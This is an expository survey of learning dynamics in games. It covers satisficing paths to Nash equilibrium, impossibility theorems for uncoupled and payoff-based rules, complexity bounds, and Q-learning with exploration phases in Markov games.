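### Going part of the way

In the game of ones and zeros, no pure satisficing path leads to the equilibrium (T, L) from any other cell. Each cell below names the players who get 1 there, and anyone else gets 0:

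| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | both | column | column |
| **M** | row | row | column |
| **B** | row | column | row |

At (M, C) only the column player is unsatisfied. Whichever pure action it picks, only one player may change action next, and reaching (T, L) requires both to change.

Suppose instead that the column player mixes L and R equally. Its expected payoff is 1/2, but R alone would give it 1. The row player, still on M, also expects 1/2, because M succeeds against L and fails against R. B succeeds against both, so it would give the row player 1. Both players are now 1/2 short of their best-response payoffs, so both may switch to any strategy, and they can jump to (T, L).

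Many other mixtures also work. Both players are unsatisfied whenever the column player plays R more often than C, but not all the time. Half of the column player's mixed strategies meet this condition, so drawing one at random would often leave both players unsatisfied. The row player can also leave both unsatisfied by mixing from the cells next to the equilibrium. At (T, C), for example, it can mix T and M equally, which again leaves both players short by one half.

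Once both are free, they could just as well jump to the game's other equilibrium, in which the row player mixes M and B equally and the column player mixes C and R equally. This is the equilibrium of the discoordination game in the bottom-right block. Each player averages 1/2 there and would get 0 by switching to T or L. The game has no further equilibria. T is a best response only if the column player always plays L, and L only if the row player always plays T, so any equilibrium other than (T, L) uses neither action. The theorem guarantees a path to some equilibrium, but not necessarily to the one with higher payoffs for both players.

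Mixing also opens the three-player game with payoffs of 9, in which play could circle forever through cells with two satisfied players. From (M, C, Y), the following path reaches the equilibrium in three moves:

| Moves made | Profile | Payoffs | Unsatisfied players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (M, C, Y) | 1, 0, 1 | 2 |
| 1 | (M, C with probability 1/4 and R with probability 3/4, Y) | 1/4, 3/4, 1 | 1 and 2 |
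| 2 | (B, L, Y) | 0, 0, 0 | all three |
| 3 | (B, L, X) | 9, 9, 9 | none |

On the cycle, player 2 moved all the way to R. Here it stops at 3/4, which makes player 1 unsatisfied (T would give it 3/4) but leaves player 2 unsatisfied too. Both players can then change strategies together, and on their second move they lose everything they were earning.

### Making everyone unsatisfied

The general proof builds the path in the same way. If the starting profile is not an equilibrium, at least one player is unsatisfied. As long as some move keeps all the unsatisfied players unsatisfied and makes at least one more player unsatisfied, we make such a move. This can happen at most n − 1 times, because each move adds at least one player to the unsatisfied group.

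If the search ends with everybody unsatisfied, all the players may change at once, and they jump to any Nash equilibrium of the game.

The harder case is a search that ends with some players still satisfied. While they keep their strategies, the unsatisfied players are playing an induced subgame among themselves. John Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, so this subgame has one, and the unsatisfied players move to it. They are then all best responding. Surprisingly, the satisfied players are still best responding too, so the whole strategy profile is an equilibrium.

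A small game shows why:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **D** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

At (U, L) the row player is the stayer and the column player is the mover, whose best response is R. Suppose the column player plays R with probability 0.9, then 0.99, then 0.999. It is unsatisfied at each of these points because R alone would give it a higher payoff. The row player stays satisfied because its expected payoff from U is 0.1, then 0.01, then 0.001, while D gives 0. When the column player plays R with certainty, U and D both give the row player 0, so U is still a best response and (U, R) is an equilibrium.

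In general, suppose there are profiles arbitrarily close to the movers' equilibrium at which all the movers are still unsatisfied. The stayers must be satisfied at each of these profiles, because otherwise another move would have been possible. A player's shortfall, the gap between what it earns and what its best response would earn, changes continuously with the players' probabilities. Since the stayers' shortfalls are zero at all these profiles, they are also zero at the movers' equilibrium.

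It remains to show that such profiles exist. Yongacoglu and colleagues do this by contradiction:

1. Go back to the profile where the search ended and have each mover shift a little probability onto all its actions, so little that every mover remains unsatisfied. Call this the blurred profile.
2. Draw a straight line from the movers' equilibrium (λ = 0) to the blurred profile (λ = 1). Everywhere on the line except possibly at λ = 0, each mover plays every one of its actions with some probability.
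3. Suppose that, near the equilibrium, at least one mover is always satisfied. There are only finitely many movers, so one of them must be satisfied at infinitely many points on the line.
4. A player who uses all its actions can be best responding only if they all earn the same. So at infinitely many points, the difference between the expected payoffs of any two of this mover's actions is zero.
5. That difference is a polynomial in λ, because it adds up payoffs multiplied by the other players' probabilities, and each probability changes linearly along the line. A polynomial with infinitely many zeros is zero everywhere.
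6. The mover is therefore indifferent, and so satisfied, at the blurred profile as well. But every mover is unsatisfied there.

With pure strategies, a player cannot approach a best response gradually. In the game of ones and zeros, the column player at (M, C) has a single best response, R, and no pure action is close to it. The jump to R can make a satisfied row player unsatisfied without ever making both players unsatisfied at once.

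The construction differs from the usual learning algorithms, which change each player's strategy in a direction that raises its payoff. Such algorithms can cycle, and Yongacoglu and colleagues suggest that players who notice a cycle should switch for a while to random or even payoff-lowering changes, then return to payoff-raising ones. They don't develop this into an algorithm or test it.

### Games with a changing state

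The theorem covers games with a single payoff table. A Markov game also has a state, such as the weather or the length of a queue, which affects the payoffs and can change with the players' actions. A player's strategy is a policy, which gives a mixed strategy for each state. The player's payoff is the expected discounted total over time, and a best response must maximise this total from every state. A player who could do better from even one state is therefore unsatisfied and may change its whole policy.

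*Satisficing Paths and Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games* had already shown that paths exist in two-player Markov games and in symmetric Markov games with any number of players. Almost all of the later proof carries over to the general case, but the step that uses the polynomial fails.

For example, suppose a player can take 0.5 now or enter a second state, where it can either take 0.5 or bet on another player's action, which pays 1 with probability λ. Ignoring discounting, entering is worth 0.5 or λ, whichever is larger, because the player will choose the better option there. The difference between entering and staying out is therefore zero for every λ up to 0.5 and positive after that. This difference can't be a polynomial in λ, because a polynomial that is zero on an interval is zero everywhere. In a Markov game, an action's value depends on the best the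 player can do afterwards, and the best choice can change along the line. Yongacoglu and colleagues saw this as a limit of their method and expected the result itself to extend.

Fu and colleagues avoid this problem by working with the values of fixed policies, which have no such kinks. Suppose a player earns 1 in every round it spends in some state, stays there with probability a after each round, and earns nothing once it has left. With a discount factor of 0.9, its expected discounted total is 1/(1 − 0.9a). This is not a polynomial, but it can be written as the infinite sum 1 + 0.9a + 0.81a² + …, and its values on any short interval determine all the others. Functions like this are called analytic. Fu and colleagues prove that a policy's value is analytic as long as the players' behaviour changes in only one state at a time.

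They therefore turn the Markov game into an ordinary game with one virtual player for each combination of real player and state. A commuter whose state is the weather becomes two virtual players, one choosing the route on dry days and the other on wet days. Each receives the commuter's expected total payoff starting from its own kind of day. On an ordinary satisficing path, the dry-day player would have to keep its route whenever that route was a best response, even if the commuter was doing badly on wet days. In the Markov game, the commuter would be free to change the dry-day route in that case.

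Grouped satisficing paths remove the mismatch. The virtual players who belong to one real player form a group. If all of them are best responding, they must keep their strategies; otherwise, they may all change. If no change in a single state can improve a policy, it is a best response overall, so a group is satisfied exactly when its real player is. A grouped path in the virtual game is therefore a satisficing path in the Markov game.

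Fu and colleagues then prove that grouped paths to equilibrium exist whenever each player's strategy set is convex and compact, payoffs are continuous and analytic in this sense, and every subgame among some of the groups has an equilibrium. They consider the profile with the fewest satisfied groups that any grouped path from the start can reach. Suppose that some move from this profile would make a satisfied group unsatisfied. Because payoffs are continuous, all sufficiently similar moves would do so too, and the profiles they lead to form an open region. At every profile in this region, some previously unsatisfied group must have become satisfied, because otherwise the number of satisfied groups would have dropped below its minimum.

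There are only finitely many groups, so by compactness one of them must be satisfied throughout some smaller open region. By convexity, straight lines connect any two strategies. Because the payoffs are analytic, the group is also satisfied along the lines from this region, and so at every profile the path can move to. These profiles include the one with the fewest satisfied groups, where this group was unsatisfied, which is a contradiction.

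So at that profile, the satisfied groups' strategies are best responses to anything the unsatisfied groups might do, like U in the small table above, and the satisfied groups stay satisfied when the others move. The unsatisfied groups can therefore move to an equilibrium of their own subgame, which puts the whole game at an equilibrium.

Finite Markov games meet all three conditions. A set of mixed strategies is convex and compact, and the values are analytic. If some players' policies are fixed, the rest are playing a smaller Markov game, and Fink proved in 1964 that every such game has an equilibrium. The single-table theorem of Yongacoglu and colleagues follows as a special case. For games with continuous choices, such as prices, a sufficient condition for the subgames to have equilibria is that each player's payoff has a single peak or plateau in its own strategy. (Fu and colleagues write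 "quasi-convex" here, but the existence theorem they rely on needs quasi-concave payoffs, which are the single-peaked kind.)

The result also covers players with limited memory. If policies may depend on the last k rounds, the state can include a record of those rounds. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, remembering one round gives four states, and remembering three gives 64. Tit-for-tat, grim trigger and Pavlov are all policies in the four-state version, and a satisficing path leads from any pair of them to some equilibrium. That equilibrium may well be a poor one, since two players who always defect are also in equilibrium.

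Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026) presented the Markov result in *Satisfaction Paths in Markov Games*, a paper at a multi-agent systems conference. They use "satisfaction path" for the same idea.

### Finding the path

None of these proofs gives players a way to find a path. Yongacoglu and colleagues stress that they choose every strategy along the path themselves, using knowledge of the whole game, and that the construction should not be read as a learning algorithm. To follow such a path, an unsatisfied player would have to know how far it could change its strategy without becoming satisfied, which depends on its own payoffs, and which players the change would make unsatisfied, which depends on the other players' payoffs.

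The last move is the most demanding because all the players must choose their parts of the same equilibrium at the same moment, so somebody must have computed it. Yongacoglu and colleagues call this computation prohibitive in general. A fixed rule for each player could carry out the moves from every starting point, but the rules would depend on all the players' payoffs and would usually change abruptly from one profile to the next. The theorem therefore doesn't contradict the impossibility results in the next section, which concern players who don't know all the payoffs.

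Random search can replace that knowledge when players use pure strategies, because each action has a positive chance of being drawn. This fails for mixed strategies, because the probability of drawing any particular mixture, including a pure action, is zero. In the game of ones and zeros, players who search this way would keep becoming unsatisfied together and would never reach (T, L) exactly.

Random draws can land near an equilibrium. Suppose both players are unsatisfied and each draws uniformly from all its mixed strategies, and that they accept any profile at which neither falls short of a best reply by more than 0.01. About one joint draw in 25 million gives an acceptable profile near (T, L), compared with about one in 6 million near the fifty-fifty equilibrium. Halving the tolerance makes both about sixteen times rarer. The players would therefore probably settle near the fifty-fifty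 equilibrium and average 1/2 each, when they could have had 1 each.

Players can again reach an equilibrium exactly if they choose from finite lists of strategies. If we add only the equal mixture of L and R to the column player's three actions, and every unsatisfied player draws uniformly from its list, then every profile has a satisficing path to (T, L), the only equilibrium that can be formed from the lists. From the other eight cells of the table, the players reach (T, L) with probability 1, after 211 to 221 revisions on average, whereas without the added mixture they would never reach it.

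The theorem doesn't identify which lists work, because its proof uses the full range of mixtures. Yongacoglu and colleagues name restricted strategy sets as a question that matters for algorithms, since many learners can represent only some of their strategies. (The section on Q-learning returns to finite lists of policies.)

### When a small shortfall counts as a win

Players who estimate their payoffs can't tell an exact best response from a near one, so a practical rule must allow a tolerance ε above 0. A player on an ε-satisficing path must keep its strategy whenever its payoff is within ε of its best-response payoff, and the path may end at any ε-equilibrium. The tolerance allows more end points, but it also prevents players who are almost best responding from changing strategy.

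When players use pure strategies, a small enough tolerance ε does not change which players are satisfied. A finite payoff table contains only finitely many shortfalls, so ε can be set below the smallest positive one.

For mixed strategies, paths to equilibrium are known to exist in two kinds of game. The argument for two-player games is in the section on regret testing. For symmetric games with any number of players, Yongacoglu and colleagues gave a different proof in 2021, in which players copy one another.

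Two players who use the same strategy in a symmetric game get the same payoff, so they are either both satisfied or both unsatisfied. Let the cohort be one player and everyone who shares its strategy. If the cohort is satisfied but play is not at an equilibrium, some player outside it is unsatisfied and can copy its strategy. If the cohort is unsatisfied, all its members can copy a player outside it. The cohort grows by at least one player each time. After at most n − 1 moves, either play has reached an equilibrium or all n players use the same strategy and are unsatisfied, in which case they can jump to an equilibrium.

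This argument doesn't use continuity or exact indifference, so it works for every tolerance. It also works for any finite list of strategies that all the players share, as long as the list contains an ε-equilibrium.

The question is open for other games with three or more players, as Yongacoglu and colleagues say in the current version of their paper on generalised weakly acyclic games. The proof for ε = 0 fails in two places.

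The polynomial argument needs exact best responses. In matching pennies, a row player who shows heads half the time is exactly best responding only if the column player does the same. With a tolerance of 0.1, the row player is satisfied whenever the column player's probability of heads is between 0.45 and 0.55. So a player can be approximately satisfied at infinitely many points on a line and unsatisfied further along it. Fu and colleagues' proof has the same requirement for a similar reason.

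The other difficulty is the approach to the movers' equilibrium. With a tolerance, every mover is satisfied at all profiles close to that equilibrium, so the movers can't stay unsatisfied all the way there. A single mover can stop where its shortfall is exactly ε, as in the two-player proof. Several movers will usually reach that point at different times. The first has to stay put while the others keep moving, and their moves may make the first mover unsatisfied again. Nobody has shown that this process must end.

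The key step in Germano and Lugosi's work on regret testing, in which unsatisfied players make satisfied ones unsatisfied, allows a tolerance. This suggests that paths to equilibrium exist in generic games when the tolerance is small enough. It would still be unclear whether they exist in games with ties or when the tolerance is larger, and engineers often have to work with both.

Another open question, raised by Fu and colleagues, is whether paths still exist when unsatisfied players may move only to strategies near their current ones. All the constructions above let an unsatisfied player switch to any strategy, whereas many learning algorithms change a strategy only a little at a time.

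## What memory and information a learning rule needs

To follow the paths in the previous section, players would have to know one another's payoffs. Usually they know less, and a rule can use only what its players know and remember. Several theorems identify combinations of knowledge and memory with which no rule of any kind reaches equilibrium in every game.

### Three players who each avoid the next

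Under an uncoupled rule, players may see everyone's actions but don't know each other's payoffs. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) proved in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* that no smooth, deterministic rule of this kind converges to equilibrium in every game. The theorem holds whether or not players try to raise their payoffs.

In one three-player game, each player chooses between two actions. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. A player gets 1 for differing and 0 for matching. In the only equilibrium, every player chooses each action with probability 1/2.

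Suppose player 3's payoff for one of the two ways of differing from player 1 rises from 1 to 1.04. Player 3 is now indifferent between its actions only if player 1 plays its first action with probability 0.51, so player 1 does this at the new equilibrium, while the others still play each action with probability one half. Player 1's equilibrium strategy depends on player 3's payoffs, which player 1 doesn't know.

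If the rule works in the altered game, player 1 must keep its probability at 0.51 when the others are at one half. Player 1's own payoffs are the same in both games, so it must also stay there in the original game, where 0.51 is not its equilibrium probability. The same argument works for any probability close to one half and for each of the three players. So when only one player drifts away from one half, its own rule does not move it back.

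Near the equilibrium, the volume of a small cloud of starting profiles shrinks at a rate equal to the sum of the players' pulls back toward their own equilibrium strategies. All three pulls are zero, so the volume does not shrink. It would have to shrink if every small disturbance died out at a steady rate, as Hart and Mas-Colell require.

A rule that moved every player straight toward the equilibrium would work, but players would need to know one another's payoffs. Hart and Mas-Colell note that knowing everyone's strategies and one's own payoffs is enough for players to be in equilibrium, but not enough to guarantee that they reach it.

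The theorem covers rules in which each player's direction of change depends only on the current strategies. Players can do better if they also keep information from the past, as momentum methods do in optimisation. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2023) shows that for a game with a mixed equilibrium, some rule of this kind converges to the equilibrium from nearby starting points, and still does if the payoffs change slightly. However, a rule that converges in one game may not converge in another.

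### A ring of equilibria

Knowing all the payoffs does not remove every obstacle. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, use this game:

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **M** | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| **B** | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

Six of the nine cells are pure equilibria: (T, L), (T, R), (M, R), (M, C), (B, C) and (B, L). Only one player's action changes between each cell and the next, and between the last and the first. All the mixtures between neighbouring cells are also equilibria, so the equilibria form a closed ring.

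The set of all strategy profiles is a solid with no holes, while the ring has a hole. A rule that moved every profile smoothly onto the ring would have to tear the solid, just as a drumhead would tear if it were pulled onto its rim. Any continuous rule must therefore fail for at least one profile.

The theorem applies only to rules that are deterministic, continuous and memoryless (the next profile depends only on the current one). Its definition of convergence is also demanding. Some quantity must fall whenever play is not at an equilibrium and take the same value at all equilibria that are connected to one another, and play must stand still at every equilibrium.

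Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) point out in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that a very simple rule, picking one equilibrium and moving straight toward it, converges from every starting point in every game. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the distance to the chosen equilibrium varies around the ring.

The theorem does not cover most of the win-stay, lose-shift rules in the earlier sections, because their unsatisfied players jump to new strategies, usually at random. Yongacoglu and colleagues show that a satisficing path to equilibrium always exists. This result is also compatible with the theorem, because those paths contain jumps.

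The ring exists only because several payoffs tie exactly, but the result for approximate equilibria does not need ties. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work, proves it for a range of games around this one, with a tolerance of up to about 0.09 when payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

For exact equilibria in two-player games without such ties, Biggar and colleagues show that convergent rules always exist, but the ones they found are hard to compute. One of these rules moves straight toward an equilibrium, so a single step gives the line on which the equilibrium lies. They prove that finding an equilibrium on a given line is easy, so a fast way to compute one step would also be a fast way to find equilibria, which computer scientists believe does not exist for games in general. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that every rule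 that always converges is hard to compute in this way, and they explain why the standard techniques are unlikely to prove it.

### One round of memory, and two

Hart and Mas-Colell proved in 2006 that, even if players may move at random, no uncoupled rule that responds only to the last round and stays the same over time reaches a pure equilibrium in every game that has one.

Hart and Mas-Colell's first counterexample is the game of ones and zeros, with their action γ as T and L, α as M and C, and β as B and R. The only pure equilibrium is (T, L). In every other cell, one player gets 1 and is satisfied while the other gets 0, and no satisficing path of pure strategies leads into (T, L). Satisfied players stayed put by assumption in the earlier section, but Hart and Mas-Colell prove that they must under rules with one round of memory.

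The row player is satisfied at (M, C). Suppose another game gives the row player the same payoffs, but the column player always does best with C. In that game (M, C) is the only pure equilibrium, so a rule that always works must have the row player repeat M. The row player has the same payoffs and sees the same last round in both games, so it must also repeat M in the original game. A similar argument applies to every satisfied player in every cell. Any one-round rule that always worked would therefore be a win-stay rule with the best-response test, and no such rule can reach (T, L).

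Unique best responses help play reach equilibrium when there are two players, as shown earlier, but not when there are three. Hart and Mas-Colell's second counterexample starts with a game in which each of three players tries to differ from the next player in a circle, and adds a third action. If all three choose the new action, each gets 6, the highest payoff in the game. But if play starts with two players on one of the old actions and the third on the other, at most one player at a time ever tries the new action, so play never reaches that outcome.

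With two rounds of memory, the following uncoupled rule reaches a pure equilibrium with probability 1 in every game that has one:

- If everyone played the same actions in the last two rounds, and a player's action is a best response, that player repeats it.
- In every other case, the player draws an action uniformly at random.

Here is one way that the rule can reach equilibrium in the game of ones and zeros:

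| Round | Play | Same as the round before? | Who redraws next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (M, C) | No | Both |
| 2 | (M, C) | Yes | Column player |
| 3 | (M, L) | No | Both |
| 4 | (T, L) | No | Both |
| 5 | (T, L) | Yes | Nobody |

A satisficing path would get stuck in round 3. The row player gets 1 at (M, L), and no other action would pay it more, but it redraws anyway because the column player has just changed its action. Both players therefore redraw, and they land on (T, L) with probability 1/9. They redraw even there, because the profile is new, and draw (T, L) again with probability 1/9. After that, both stay there forever.

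The second round of memory lets satisfied players respond to other players' dissatisfaction, which they can't observe directly. If an action profile repeats while some player is unsatisfied, that player will soon change its action, and everyone else can then change theirs. Young's trial-and-error rule spreads discontent in a similar way, through changes in payoffs.

In this game the search takes about 104 rounds on average if the last two rounds differed and play is not at (T, L). It takes far longer with more players, because they have to reach an equilibrium by chance and then repeat it by chance. With ten players, two actions each and a single equilibrium, the search takes about a million rounds. Hart and Mas-Colell report a result by Aniol Llorente that one player needs to remember only one round if all the others remember two.

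### Mixed equilibria need a different kind of memory

For mixed equilibria, Hart and Mas-Colell use a longer version of the same idea. Players look back over an even number of rounds. If the second half exactly repeats the first, and a player's action frequencies are close to a best response to the others' frequencies, the player continues the cycle. Otherwise, the player chooses an action at random.

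Each player's long-run frequencies then settle close to an equilibrium, but their joint play may still be far from one. In matching pennies, the players could keep alternating between both showing heads and both showing tails. Each would show heads half the time, as in equilibrium, but the row player would win every round.

The rule also doesn't make players randomise as they would in equilibrium. No uncoupled rule that looks back over a fixed number of rounds can ensure that players' round-by-round probabilities converge to an equilibrium, even approximately, in every game. To see why, suppose play settled near an equilibrium in which every player uses all its actions. Every possible sequence of recent rounds would then eventually occur, so each player would have to use nearly the same probabilities after all of them. Those probabilities could depend only on the player's own payoffs, but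 its equilibrium probabilities depend on the other players' payoffs, as in the three-player example.

Hart and Mas-Colell show that players can overcome this with the same finite amount of memory if they can choose what to keep in it. For instance, a player could remember a strategy that passed a test long ago.

### Players who see only their own payoffs

Unlike a payoff-based rule, the two-round rule requires players to see one another's actions and know their own payoff tables. Babichenko (2010), in *Completely Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibria*, proved that no payoff-based rule with finite memory makes the share of rounds spent at a pure equilibrium tend to 1 in almost all games that have one. The published version, Babichenko (2012), states that no payoff-based rule makes play itself converge to pure equilibria with probability 1 in almost all such games.

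A simplified argument shows the difficulty for rules that have to work whatever the players remember at the start. In the table with U and D from the first section, (D, R) is the only equilibrium and pays both players 0. If a rule with finite memory succeeds there, the players must eventually reach a state of memory from which they play (D, R) forever. Now change the row player's payoff at (U, R) from −1 to 1:

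| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **D** | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

The only equilibrium is now (U, R), which pays both players 1. But players who start with that same memory play (D, R), get 0 as before, and never leave. The row player could find out that U has become better only by continuing to try it, and in the original game each trial takes play away from equilibrium.

This is compatible with the guarantee that Young's rule keeps play at equilibrium "most of the time". Rarer experiments bring the share of rounds at equilibrium closer to 100%, but for any fixed experimentation rate, the share settles below 100%.

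The modified rule of Taupin and colleagues lets players stop, but only in games where some profile gives everyone the highest possible payoff, and the players must know that payoff. Germano and Lugosi's version of regret testing converges with probability 1 in generic games, but its players must keep track of time as their settings tighten, which they cannot do with finite memory. Their version may also converge to a mixed equilibrium in a game that has a pure one.

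Babichenko also proved that a payoff-based rule with finite memory can reach *approximate* equilibria and, from some point on, play one in every round. Players can keep experimenting while they play an approximate equilibrium. For example, a row player at (D, R) in the original table can keep testing U 1% of the time, because it then earns only 0.01 less than its best response would.

### How long the search must take

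These theorems concern what players can eventually reach. To study how long this takes, researchers treat learning as a communication problem. As *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) explains, each player under an uncoupled rule starts out knowing only its own payoffs, just as each party in a communication problem starts with only part of the data.

Suppose each player marks the cells of the payoff table in which they are best responding. A pure equilibrium is a cell that every player has marked, but players cannot see each other's marks and can exchange information only through their actions. With thirty players and two actions each, the table has more than a billion cells, while each round of play conveys only thirty yes-or-no answers. *How Long to Equilibrium?* (Hart and Mansour, 2010) uses this approach to show that the time needed to reach an exact equilibrium can grow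 exponentially with the number of players.

The problem remains even if play only has to reach an approximate equilibrium. *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016) proves that, for some fixed tolerance, the number of rounds any uncoupled rule needs grows exponentially with the number of players, even if each has only two actions. For two players, it grows at least as some power of the number of actions. Payoff-based rules have even less information, so the same limits apply to them.

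This answers the question that regret testing left open by showing that no uncoupled rule avoids exponential growth in every game. The best possible rule may still need fewer than the ten billion blocks estimated for regret testing with ten players. According to the 2016 paper, all known uncoupled rules that reach approximate equilibria rely on exhaustive search, in which a player who finds that it is doing badly picks a new action at random instead of looking for a better one. The bounds concern the hardest games, so players may find equilibria much faster in games with helpful structure.

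### Settling for less than a best response

Players might search faster if they accepted a weaker target, and Pradelski and Tarbush proposed one in 2025. In a k-satisficing equilibrium, every player uses one of its k best actions against what the others are doing. With k = 1, this is a pure equilibrium. The weakest nontrivial version requires only that no player use its worst action. This is a different idea from a satisficing path, on which players are satisfied only with a best response.

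Rock-paper-scissors has no pure equilibrium, but if both players show rock, each is using its second-best action, since paper would win and scissors would lose. The three ties are therefore 2-satisficing equilibria. In the game of ones and zeros, every cell is a 2-satisficing equilibrium, because an unsatisfied player always has exactly one better action. With only two actions, avoiding the worst is the same as best responding, so the discoordination game still has no profile in which both players avoid their worst action.

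A profile in which nobody uses their worst action is a weaker target than a pure equilibrium and often easier to meet, but *Avoiding the Worst* (Ahunbay, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) shows that it can be just as hard to find. The result covers games with many players, where a short program calculates the payoffs because a full table would be too large. Deciding whether such a game has a profile of this kind is NP-complete, as it is for pure equilibria, for any fixed number of actions per player from two upwards. A proposed profile is easy to check, but no algorithm can quickly decide every case unless P = NP.

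This limits learning rules too. If a rule that takes little computation quickly found these profiles in every game that has them, simulating it would be a fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem. In potential games, where improving moves always end at a pure equilibrium, players who best respond in turn can need exponentially many moves. Ahunbay and colleagues show that in these games even finding a profile in which everyone avoids their worst action is as hard as finding a pure equilibrium.

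The search becomes easy only if some players are allowed to do badly. Suppose each player has ten actions and picks one uniformly at random. Whatever the others do, each player has at least a 90% chance of avoiding its worst action and at least a 10% chance of best responding. So there must be a profile in which at least 90% of players avoid their worst action, and one in which at least 10% best respond. Ahunbay and colleagues give a fast randomised algorithm that finds a profile of either kind. Raising either share by any fixed amount makes the problem NP-hard.

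## Q-learning agents in games with changing states

Most rules in the earlier sections are for games that repeat one payoff table. In a Markov game, each state has its own table, and players choose policies instead of single actions. The definitions of a satisficing path and a generalised weakly acyclic game carry over, but a player has more trouble telling whether it is satisfied, because a good action may raise its payoff only several rounds later.

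### A game with two states

In their work on generalised weakly acyclic games, Yongacoglu and colleagues give an example with two states and a discount factor of 0.5. They state it in costs. Subtracting each cost from 9 gives these payoffs for state 1:

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 9, 9 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **M** | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

and these for state 2:

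| | W | Z |
|---|---|---|
| **X** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Y** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Play moves from state 1 to state 2 when the row player plays M or B and the column player plays C or R. It returns to state 1 only when the players choose (X, W).

A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state, so each player has six such policies. The only equilibrium in these policies is (T, X) against (L, W). Starting from state 1, the players get 9 in every round, for a discounted total of 18. Starting from state 2, they get 0 in the first round from the action pair (X, W), which returns them to state 1, so their total is 9. A player who switched to the cell with payoff 1 would keep play in state 2 and get a total of 2.

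Players who make only improving changes may never reach equilibrium. Suppose the row player uses (M, X) and the column player uses (C, Z). The column player does badly in state 1, and its only improvement is (R, Z). The row player then moves to (B, X), the column player goes back to (C, Z), and the row player returns to (M, X), so play cycles as in the discoordination game. On a satisficing path, the column player may switch to (L, W) instead, which makes both players worse off and leaves both unsatisfied. The row player can then move to (T, X), which brings play to the equilibrium.

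### What a Q-learner learns

A player who doesn't know the tables can estimate the Q-value of each action in each state, as the Q-learners in the prisoner's dilemma did. Against (M, X), the column player's Q-values in state 1 are 1 for L, 1 for C and 2 for R. In state 2 they are 1 for W and 2 for Z. A policy is a best response exactly when it picks an action with the highest Q-value in every state. The policy (C, Z) is not a best response, because in state 1 the Q-value of C is 1 lower than that of R.

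After each round, a Q-learner moves one entry of its table toward a target, which is its payoff plus the discounted best entry for the next state. Suppose the row player plays M in state 1 and the column player plays C. The row player gets 1 and the game moves to state 2, where the row player's best entry is 2, so the target is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. With a step size of 0.1, an entry of 1.5 rises to 1.55.

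If the other players never change their policies, a Q-learner's table converges to the true Q-values with probability 1, provided the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often and its step sizes shrink at a suitable rate.

This guarantee no longer applies when all the agents learn at once. If the column player switches from C to R, the target for M in state 1 falls from 2 to 1, and the target for B rises from 1 to 2. The row player's table still reflects the column player's old policy. Once the row player has updated its table and changed its own policy, the column player's table is out of date too. In some early experiments with several Q-learners in one environment, play didn't settle.

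### Exploration phases

Gürdal Arslan and Serdar Yüksel adapted Q-learning to Markov games in 2017 by having players hold their policies fixed for long stretches, which they called exploration phases. The idea comes from regret testing, where a player keeps one hat for a whole day. During a phase, each player faces an environment that stands still, so ordinary Q-learning works. The players revise their policies only between phases. (Another approach uses two learning speeds, with quick updates for values and slow ones for policies, so that the environment changes little while a player measures it.)

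In Arslan and Yüksel's algorithm, a player whose policy was not close to a best response could switch only to one that was. It converges in weakly acyclic games, where such switches can always lead to an equilibrium. Yongacoglu and colleagues changed that step to let the player switch to anything. Each player sees the state, its own actions and its own payoffs, and does the following:

1. It starts a phase with some deterministic policy as its baseline.
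2. In each round it takes the baseline action for the current state. With a small probability, it instead picks an action uniformly at random.
3. It updates the Q-value of the action it took.
4. At the end of the phase it checks every state. If the baseline action's Q-value is within a tolerance of the best one in all of them, the player keeps its policy.
5. Otherwise it keeps the policy with some fixed probability, and with the remaining probability draws a new one uniformly from all its deterministic policies.
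6. It resets its Q-values and starts the next phase.

The tolerance must be smaller than the smallest gap between two different Q-values in the game. The experiments in step 2 must also be rare, because they distort what the other players measure. For example, a player facing (C, Z) occasionally faces L, R or W instead.

### The theorem and what it asks for

Suppose the game is generalised weakly acyclic and the players follow this algorithm with a small enough tolerance and rare enough experiments. Yongacoglu and colleagues prove three results, which depend on the length of the phases:

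- For any probability below 1, there is a phase length that puts the baseline policies at an equilibrium with at least that probability in every sufficiently late phase.
- If the phases grow without limit, the probability tends to 1.
- If the phases grow fast enough, the baseline policies settle at one equilibrium permanently, with probability 1.

The last result establishes the strongest of the three kinds of convergence from the first section, but only for the baselines. The players keep experimenting, so with two players, three actions each and a 10% experimentation rate, both take their baseline action in only about 87% of rounds.

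The proof treats the policies as a Markov chain, as in the three-by-three games, except that players can misjudge their policies. If every player judges correctly for enough phases in a row, play has a positive chance of following a satisficing path to an equilibrium, where it stays as long as the judgments remain correct. Longer phases make mistakes rarer without changing the chance of finding the path. For example, if the players find an equilibrium in 1% of phases and abandon one by mistake in 0.1%, they are at equilibrium about 91% of the time. If mistakes are ten times rarer, they are there 99% of the time.

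The theorem also assumes that some sequence of joint actions leads from any state to any other. Without this, the players might never visit some states and so couldn't learn what to do in them. The sequence can be very unlikely and still satisfy the assumption. The required phase length depends largely on how often the players visit the rarest state.

Yongacoglu and colleagues simulated a version of the two-state game in which both players have three actions in each state, so each has nine policies and there are 81 pairs. In the only equilibrium pair, both players always choose their first action. In a quarter of rounds, the next state is random regardless of what the players do. The players experiment 10% of the time, and an unsatisfied player redraws its policy with probability one half.

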